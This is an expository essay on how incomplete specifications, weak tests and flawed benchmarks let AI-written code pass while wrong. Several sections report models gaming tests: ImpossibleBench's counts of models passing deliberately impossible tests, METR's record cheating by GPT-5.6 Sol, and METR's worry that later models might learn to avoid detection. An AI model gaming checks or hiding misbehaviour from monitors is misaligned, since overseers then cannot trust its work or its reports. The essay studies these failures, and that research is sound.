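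Misu and colleagues went further and gave the models only the code, with its names removed, so the scores measure how well the specifications agree with an existing program. If that program doesn't do what its users want, a specification that describes it perfectly will have the same fault.

### Inferring the rule from the code

Much existing software has no written specification, so a model that looks for bugs has to work out what the code was meant to do. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python functions from their code and documentation and tests them on generated inputs. The agent reported hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. Anthropic reviewed the reports by hand to avoid sending false alarms to maintainers. Such reviews are necessary because a failed test may mean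 that the model inferred a property the library's developers never promised.

Inferring the intended rule is often the hard part. In Anthropic's study of logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found nearly all of the 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule each one broke, but at best about half when it had to infer the rule. The bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, came from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. According to Help Net Security, the model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions.

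This scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's explanation, but an input could trigger a bug by luck. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning. The fuzzing results make this assumption plausible, because fuzzing with the model's help found no bugs when the model had to infer the rule and only one when the researchers supplied it.

Newer models were much better at inferring the rule. Without being given it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2 found five of these nine and ten of the other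 twelve, while Opus 4.5 found one of the nine and Sonnet 4.5 found none. Memory therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, though nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate.

A tool can also record the rules a model infers so that people can correct them. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which a model adds its rules to the code as assertions. One rule might be that two parts of a program agree on the number of channels in a file. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that come closer and closer to violating the assertion. If it finds an input that violates the assertion, either the program or the rule is wrong, and someone has to decide which. On two collections of known bugs, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other AI agents.

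### One misreading in both code and tests

In the refund example, a model might write a test in which a customer orders on 1 March, returns the goods on 5 April and gets no refund. The program passes because the test and the code follow from the same misreading. A developer may mistake the pass for independent confirmation that the code is correct.

Tests can give much less protection against a misread request when they come from the same reading as the code. Suppose a model misreads one request in 20. If it writes the code and the tests from a single reading, both are wrong for one request in 20. If a second author wrote the tests from an independent reading, and also misread one request in 20, both would be wrong for only one request in 400, and not always in the same way.

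Even separate authors don't make independent mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on a proposal for making software more reliable: have several teams write the same program, then take a majority vote on each result. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. All worked from the same specification, without collaborating.

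Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. Independent failures would have coincided far less often. Several students had assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer calculates with limited precision. The students had not copied from each other, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

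Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured a closely related effect in language models, where a mistake in the code carries over into the specification. They gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with its task description. The models had to write a specification for checking the program against the description, and were not told that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make the verification fail.

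The models wrote 1,730 specifications in valid notation, and 185 of them, or 11%, let the faulty program pass. The researchers classed 111 of these as misled, meaning that the specification followed the faulty code instead of the task, and 74 as too weak. For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification classed as correct. The researchers sorted the specifications by running them on test cases, a method that agreed only moderately well with human judgement.

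The 11% probably understates how often models write specifications that a faulty program meets, because verification often fails for other reasons. When a program had nested loops, the verifier could prove almost nothing, and only five of 424 valid specifications let a faulty program pass. For the simplest programs, with no branches or loops, 60 of 210 did, or 29%. Correct programs of this kind passed 68% of the time. If automatic proof improves, fewer faulty programs will be rejected only because the verifier couldn't complete a proof. But the better model had the problem less often, with a rate on the simplest programs of 13% for GPT-5.5 and 43% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

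Another example from the study suggests why models might follow the code. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by adding every cell next to its sides. A correct program computes this as 2n(n − 1) + 1, where n is the size of the diamond. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it at once. When also given the task, the model defined the number step by step, as the task does, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula.

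The step-by-step specification is closer to what the user asked for, but the copied one is easier to prove. Copying a wrong formula from the program would have made the proof just as easy. Across 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they saw both the code and the task, and 9.3% when they saw the task but only the first line of the function. Judging specifications by how often proofs succeed can therefore favor ones that capture little of the task.

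As a precaution, Wang and colleagues had models work out what the task required before seeing the code, but the number of correct specifications for faulty programs barely changed, from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. When the models could also revise their work using the verifier's messages and a second opinion from a language model, the number rose to 799. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it, perhaps because the verifier's messages led it back towards the faulty code.

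The study used code written by people, so it doesn't measure how often one model makes the same mistake in both the code and the specification. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them. But the results show that when a model is asked for a separate specification, it may not judge independently what the code should do.

The same caution applies to reviews by several copies of one model. At Anthropic, according to @IT, some agents look for bugs in each change to Claude Code, and others vote on whether each finding is real. Voting can remove findings that only one agent would have made, but it can't add knowledge that every agent lacks. If all of them count the 30 days from the order date, none will report the refused refund as a bug.

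## Code selected because it passes an incomplete check

Passing a test suite is good evidence that a program is correct if somebody wrote the program carefully before running the tests. It is weaker evidence if a language model writes one program after another and stops at the first that passes, because each wrong program has a chance of passing. How much weaker depends on how often the model gets the task right and how often a wrong program passes.

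Suppose a model gets an easy task right in 60% of its attempts, and the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones. On a hard task the model is right only 1% of the time, but the tests are stricter and pass only 5% of wrong programs. In 10,000 attempts at each task, the results would be:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all of which pass | 6,000 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 4,000 | 9,900 |
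| Wrong programs that pass | 400 | 495 |
| Share of passing programs that are right | 94% | 17% |

The hard task has the better tests, but five in six of the programs that pass them are wrong, because there are so many more wrong programs. For 94% of the passing programs to be right, the tests could let through only about one in 1,500 wrong programs.

### Fifty attempts at a hard task

A single attempt at the hard task passes about 5.95% of the time. If the model makes fifty attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0595)⁵⁰, or about 95%.

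Over 100 such tasks, single attempts would produce about one right program and five wrong ones that pass. The other 94 would fail, so the developer would know the model couldn't do them. With up to fifty attempts per task, the developer would receive about 16 right programs and 79 wrong ones that pass, and only five tasks would end without a pass. Retrying produces 15 more right programs, which helps if the developer has another way to recognise them, but it also removes most of the failures that would have served as a warning.

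These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Attempts by the same model are usually related, and this can change the answer in either direction:

- Suppose the model always solves one hard task in 100 and never solves the other 99. It is still right in 1% of attempts. Fifty attempts would now produce a pass on about 92% of tasks, but only about 1% of the accepted programs would be right.
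- Suppose instead that the tests for one task in 20 pass every wrong program, and the tests for the other 19 pass none. On average, 5% of wrong programs still pass. Fifty attempts would produce a pass on about 43% of tasks, and 88% of the accepted programs would be right.

A developer who knows only the average rates therefore can't tell how far to trust a program that passed after many attempts.

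The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. An agent that reads the error messages and revises its code is fitting the code to the tests, so its wrong programs may pass more than 5% of the time.

### Automated repair and larger test suites

Researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote much code. Many wrong sorting functions can pass five tests. A person trying to write a sort would rarely produce one of them, but nothing steers a search away from them if it accepts any function that passes.

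Some early program repair systems made many small changes to a faulty program and accepted any change that made it pass its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the repairs reported for three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Because of experimental errors, most of the reported repairs didn't pass the tests they were supposed to have passed. The overwhelming majority of the accepted repairs were wrong and amounted to deleting part of what the program did.

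Deleting a feature can make every test pass if the test suite contains a test that triggers a fault in the feature but none that checks whether the feature works. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that tries only deletions. It produced at least as many correct repairs as each of the other three systems, so their more elaborate searches had added little.

Also in 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues called the problem overfitting, a term from statistics for a model that fits its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. They used automated tools to repair students' programs with one test suite, then checked the repairs with a second suite that the tools had not used. Many repairs failed the second suite, and some broke behaviour that had worked before.

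The same method revealed weak tests in HumanEval, which had an average of 9.6 tests for each of its 164 problems. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT proposed difficult inputs, EvalPlus made many variations of them, and HumanEval's reference solutions supplied the expected outputs.

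One problem was to return the common elements of two lists, in sorted order and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. The original tests used small numbers that happened to come out in order, so the program passed. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, it returned 8, 1, 6.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, measuring the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. With the larger suite, the maximum drop in that chance ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the larger suite, so weak tests can change rankings as well as inflate scores.

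Liu and colleagues also selected a smaller suite, with 16.1 tests per problem, by choosing tests that covered more code, caught more deliberately inserted bugs or caught wrong programs from other models. This suite was about as effective as the full one, so the choice of tests mattered more than their number. They also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

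A test suite of any size can miss things that people want but that are hard to test, such as readable code. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the projects' developers had written for their own solutions. The model passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time.

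METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, four of which had passed. They judged that none could go into the project without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the developers had spent on an average task.

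Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain these projects. In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 submissions by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from real projects and grades submissions with hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each submission.

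Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions. When METR showed them human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that a model with 34% of its submissions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

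Some of the rejected code did not solve the problem or broke something else, but some was only badly written. Whether bad style counts as wrong depends on what the developer wants. It may not matter to someone who plans to use a script once, but the maintainers of a large project have to work with the code for years. METR also gave the models only one attempt, whereas people usually get comments and try again. It expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

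The models couldn't see the grading tests, so METR's results mainly show how much the tests leave out, not what happens when a model tries to pass them. But training can also favour code that passes, because developers often reward models for answers that pass an automatic check. METR suggests that models trained this way may perform better on work that a machine can grade than on work that it can't.

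### Tests that reject right programs

The calculation at the start assumed that right programs always pass, but a test suite can also be too strong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the collection's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they are not a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%:

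- In 49 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make a tool read Python's type labels. The tests relied on a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution with a different name for that function would fail.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
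- The other seven had various other faults.

These 82 problems make up 16% of the collection, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more. Epoch AI, a research institute, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 rejected submissions to 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. The results differ partly because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests. METR also judged submissions written by models, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the problems and their tests were fair. A sample of 27 problems is also too small to rule out a much higher rate.

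Unfair tests favor models that saw the solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI has an interest in attributing its models' failures to the tests, but it also counted tests that let incomplete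 work pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must be broken ones that the best model passed. By the agents' count, weak tests could explain about half of these passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or found some other way to pass.

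Tests that are too strong also make a pass less reliable. If the tests in the hard-task calculation rejected half of the right programs and still passed 5% of the wrong ones, the share of passing programs that are right would fall from 17% to 9%.

### Tests that no right program can pass

In the extreme case, the tests reject every correct program, so any program that passes is wrong. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this situation deliberately in *ImpossibleBench* to see what models would do. They altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, another collection of programming problems, to contradict the descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, and they counted every pass as cheating.

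GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. The researchers found that several changes to the setup affected these rates:

- **Instructions.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, they reduced it only from 66% to 54%.
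- **A way to stop.** When models could flag a task for a person and end the attempt, GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.
- **Repeated submissions.** Allowing models to submit again after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. It raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

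Wrong programs passed modestly more often with repeated submissions, which supports the concern that feedback from the tests helps models get wrong programs through. The rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where a correct program can usually pass. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some passes may also have resulted from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 argued that a changed test preserved compatibility with older software, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misread the task.

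A second language model that reviewed records of the attempts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

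| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

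METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would worry if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean monitoring result is weaker evidence if the developer kept changing the model until it got one, just as passing a test is weaker evidence after fifty attempts.

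### When an objective omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about optimising an incomplete objective. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person is better off when any of them rises. Once the limited resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

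One of their examples is a website that recommends articles or videos. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the machine raises these two at the expense of the others. The total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the machine can still raise the proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

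The theorem covers a much wider range of cases. Let U(s) be the person's utility in a state s of the world, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the resources are sufficient for that state. Both functions are continuous and rise with every attribute. The key assumption is that for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The theorem states that for any u, however low, optimising a proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof has three steps:

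1. Call a state acceptable if the resources are sufficient for it and its utility is at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value.
2. Starting from that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This gives a higher proxy value than any acceptable state has.
3. A machine that makes the proxy as high as possible must therefore end up outside the acceptable states.

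The argument doesn't depend on how the machine searches, so a better search algorithm would not prevent the loss. The assumption is also necessary, because if it doesn't hold, the machine can maximise at least one proxy without permanently lowering utility.

A test suite doesn't fit the model exactly, because its score stops rising once every test passes, and the theorem assumes a proxy that always increases with its attributes. The theorem fits better when the target is open-ended, as when someone tells an agent to make a program as fast as possible and the agent keeps sacrificing readability for speed. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends. On the website, the first part of the process made things better, so stopping early would have helped.

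Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under further assumptions, including that the benefit of raising an attribute doesn't grow as the attribute rises. In the first remedy, the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, but the proxy may rise only a little or not at all. On the website, all the resources are already in use, so the machine could not raise revenue and engagement together without taking from diversity or well-being. SWE-bench applies a version of this remedy by requiring solutions to pass tests of unrelated functions, but those tests protect only the behaviour they check.

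In the second remedy, the person regularly updates the proxy to contain the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good. On the website, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the machine. This remedy guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the machine might destroy resources for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

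Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that would benefit most and least from extra resources, and the machine leaves all the others alone. But the person must know at every step how much each attribute matters, including those missing from the current proxy. In the model, people know everything they value and merely can't put it all into one objective. A developer who hasn't noticed that any user can delete another user's data would not know to cover that in the next proxy.

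## When an incomplete specification is good enough

Most programs have incomplete specifications when they go into use, and most of the gaps do little harm. Whether a gap is tolerable depends on how likely it is to cause a failure, how much harm the failure would do, how soon someone would notice, whether anyone could undo the harm, and who decides what happens in cases the specification doesn't cover. Three faults from earlier examples differ widely on these points.

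| | Refund period runs from the order date | Any user can delete another user's data | Reverse thrust stays locked after landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | High whenever deliveries are slow | Low among ordinary users, high once an attacker looks | Very low on any one landing |
| Harm | The price of a kettle | The loss of someone's data | Possibly deaths |
| Time until someone notices | Days, if the customer complains | Perhaps weeks | Seconds, but too late |
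| Remedy | Pay the refund | Restore a backup, if one exists | None |
| Who fills the gap | Shop staff, if they can overrule the program | Nobody, until a developer adds the missing rule | Nobody in time |

How long a failure goes unnoticed can matter as much as how often it happens. Suppose the refund program wrongly refuses five customers a day, each owed $30. If the shop finds out after three days, it owes $450, but after a year it owes $54,750, and many of the customers will have gone elsewhere. A shop that reads its complaints can therefore tolerate a weaker specification than one that doesn't.

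Multiplying the likelihood of a failure by the loss it would cause gives the average loss, which is a reasonable guide when losses are small and frequent but a poor one when a single failure could kill people or ruin a company. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same average loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but few companies would treat them as equal. Safety engineers therefore set stricter limits on how often a failure may happen when its consequences are worse.

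### Tolerable failure rates

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four "safety integrity levels". Each level has one range of failure rates for protection that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that must keep people safe continuously.

| Level | Failures per occasion when the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
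|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and an automatic system is meant to release it. If a failure would kill several people, the company and its regulator might tolerate one failure every 50,000 years. The system could then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act, which puts it at level 3. If a failure would cause only a minor injury, they might tolerate one every 500 years. The system could then fail once in every 50 times, which puts it at level 1. The standard does not set how many deaths or injuries are acceptable, so others have to decide that.

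In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that society set similar limits for AI systems. They describe a "societal risk curve", which gives the acceptable number of harmful events per year for each size of event.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often such parts fail. Software doesn't wear out, but fails whenever a case arises that its code or specification handles wrongly. For software, IEC 61508 therefore recommends development methods instead of relying on a measured rate, and its recommendations are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A team can follow all of them and still overlook a hazard.

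Even a well-measured rate can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once human drivers are used to autonomous cars, they might drive more aggressively around them, and a rate measured in earlier test drives would then no longer apply.

### A chain of four translations

The likelihood of a failure also depends on the number of translations between what people want and the code. Suppose a shop owner writes down what she wants, one language model turns her request into requirements, another turns the requirements into postconditions, and a third writes the code. If each of these four translations preserves a given wish 97% of the time, independently of the others, the wish reaches the code intact with probability 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%.

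Suppose that a check after each translation catches 80% of the errors, and that someone corrects every error it catches. The error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and 97.6% of wishes (0.994⁴) are still correct after four steps. A checker that tends to misread things in the same way as the writer might catch only 20% of the errors. The error rate per step is then 2.4%, and only 90.7% of wishes are still correct.

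These differences grow when a program has to satisfy many wishes. The table gives the chance that 20 wishes all survive.

| | One wish survives | All 20 survive |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 88.5% | 9% |
| Checks that catch 20% of errors | 90.7% | 14% |
| A perfect proof of the last step only | 91.3% | 16% |
| Checks that catch 80% of errors | 97.6% | 62% |

A proof that the code meets its postconditions removes every error from the last translation but none from the other three. At these rates, it achieves little more than the weak checks.

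The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the same 3% of wishes went wrong at every step, perhaps because they were hard to put into words, 97% would come through correctly, compared with 88% if no wish went wrong twice. The 88.5% figure is therefore close to the worst case. A later step may also correct an earlier error, as when a programmer who knows the shop realises that the 30 days should start at delivery.

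The figure of 97% is only an illustration, and models can do much worse on hard material. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could read 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. At that rate, only 13% of statements would still be faithful after four translations. They also cite a study in which language models reviewed specifications of Rust programs and caught three quarters of the faulty ones. That is close to the stronger check in the example, but the average doesn't show how often a reviewer catches misreadings it shares with the writer. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that these steps need experts.

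### Proofs that span several layers

In some systems, a mistake in the middle of the chain cannot spoil the result. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, a blog post on trustworthy AI, describes a light bulb that people can control over the internet. A single proof covers the program, the compiler and the processor. Such a proof connects four statements:

- T describes what the whole device should do, for example that the bulb switches on only after a valid command.
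- L defines the programming language in which the program is written.
- M defines the machine language into which the compiler translates the program.
- H describes how the hardware's basic circuits behave.

One proof shows that M follows from H, because the processor works correctly. A second shows that L follows from M, because the compiler works correctly, and a third shows that T follows from L. Together they show that T follows from H. L and M do not appear in this result, although each may be as long as a book.

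Suppose the program sometimes reads the 101st item of a list of 100, and its proof assumes that this returns a harmless default value. In C, this read has undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything, including removing safety checks elsewhere in the program. If the program's proof and the compiler's proof use different definitions of the language, both can succeed and the device can still fail. A proof of the whole device has to use the same definition for both. The compiler's proof then fails if the definition guarantees the default value, and the program's proof fails if it doesn't, so the developers discover the mismatch before they complete the proof.

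A mistake in L can survive the proofs only if T still holds despite it. For example, L might state that division rounds up, although the official language rounds down. If the compiler's proof succeeds anyway, the compiled code also rounds up, as the program's proof assumes. L and the compiler are then wrong in the same way, which might cause trouble in another program, but the bulb still behaves as T requires. A reviewer therefore needs to check only T, H and the rest of the trusted base, such as the proof checker.

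This works only if formal proofs connect all the layers. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers wanted Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several computers in agreement. Claude almost exactly reproduced the description in the original research paper on Etcd's method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct notation but about 46% for agreement with the code. A proof about a description like this may establish nothing about the program. Running the description and the program on the same inputs will reveal some of the differences with little effort, but it can't prove that the two always agree.

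A proof of the whole device also can't correct T. A mistake in L shows up because one proof has to establish L and another has to use it. No proof has to use T, because the only thing above T is what people want. If a language model writes T so that the refund period starts on the order date, the final theorem guarantees, down to the circuits, that the shop will wrongly refuse to refund the kettle.

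T is much shorter than everything beneath it, but reviewing it still takes care. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated it into Lean but added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean can prove it. A reviewer would have to notice a single symbol to see that the proof doesn't support the original claim.

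### Putting specifications where they help most

Lahiri argues that developers can start with a few tests at the points where a request is most likely to be misunderstood, and add postconditions and proofs only as they need more reliability. Early tests take little effort and can remove large errors. For example, one question is enough to settle which of the two meanings of "remove duplicates" the user intends. Some stronger specifications are also worth the effort, such as class invariants, which are conditions that a data structure must satisfy whenever no operation on it is under way. Lahiri estimates that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions.

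A team can also specify some parts of a system completely and others hardly at all. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate prose standards for network data into a specialised formal language. A verified tool then generates the code that reads the data. 3DGen has produced code for 20 standard formats. Attackers often target code that reads network data, so a complete specification may be worth the effort there, while a few tests may be enough for the colours of a settings page.

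An unlikely misunderstanding can do more harm than a likely one. Suppose a team has time to settle only one of two open questions in a specification. If it leaves open how to order a list of search results, there is a 30% chance that it will choose the wrong order, which would cost $100 to fix. If it leaves open who can delete accounts, there is a 1% chance that it will let the wrong people do so, which would cost $1 million. The expected losses are $30 and $10,000, so the team should settle the second question.

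Lahiri wants tools to rank specifications by the bugs they would prevent, and the ranking could account for how much harm each bug would do. But a tool can rank only the questions it finds. TiCoder misses any question on which all its candidate programs agree, and Lahiri acknowledges that producing enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Partial specifications are therefore safest where a missed question would do little harm, or where the team has separately listed the things that must never happen.

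### Several safeguards

A proof doesn't have to prevent every failure if other safeguards can catch what it misses. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that verification can't make AI safe by itself but belongs in a portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues, who hope for much more from verification, also recommend several layers of protection.

Combining safeguards can greatly reduce failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that uses two different kinds of sensor to detect obstacles. If each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. Safeguards can also protect each other's weak points. The proofs for lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct, but it had a bug. A simple check on the stated file size would have kept malicious archives from reaching that bug.

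The main objection is that safeguards may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. More checks based on the same specification would not expose the wrongly refused refund. A customer complaint would, because the customer knows when the kettle arrived. Developers can therefore learn more by examining the source of each safeguard's information about what people want than by counting the safeguards.

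### Specifying limits on harm

Someone who can't specify everything a system should do may still be able to specify what it must never do. Dalrymple and colleagues build on this idea in their proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
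- A verifier shows that the system meets the safety specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This closely resembles Zave and Jackson's condition W, S ⊢ R, with the world model as W and the safety specification as R. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 7, a specification would include everything people might want in every context. Level 3 requires only limited safety properties that are fairly easy to formalise. As near-term examples, they suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

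They also allow for the world model to be wrong. A self-driving car might have a full set of rules for familiar conditions and a smaller set for everything else. A monitor would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and, if they didn't, hand control to a simpler backup system. The backup would have to bring the car safely to a stop, because switching everything off at high speed would be dangerous.

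A limit on harm has an advantage over an open-ended goal, because a system can satisfy the limit completely and then has no reason to push further. Dalrymple and colleagues require that every safety specification can be completely satisfied in this way. But the system may have other goals that push it against the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that if the limit is only a rough substitute for what people mean by harm, a powerful system may meet it and still do harm.

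Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build the world models this approach needs. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the lander's software for certain internal faults, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If a proof removed all of that risk, about 40% of missions would still fail.

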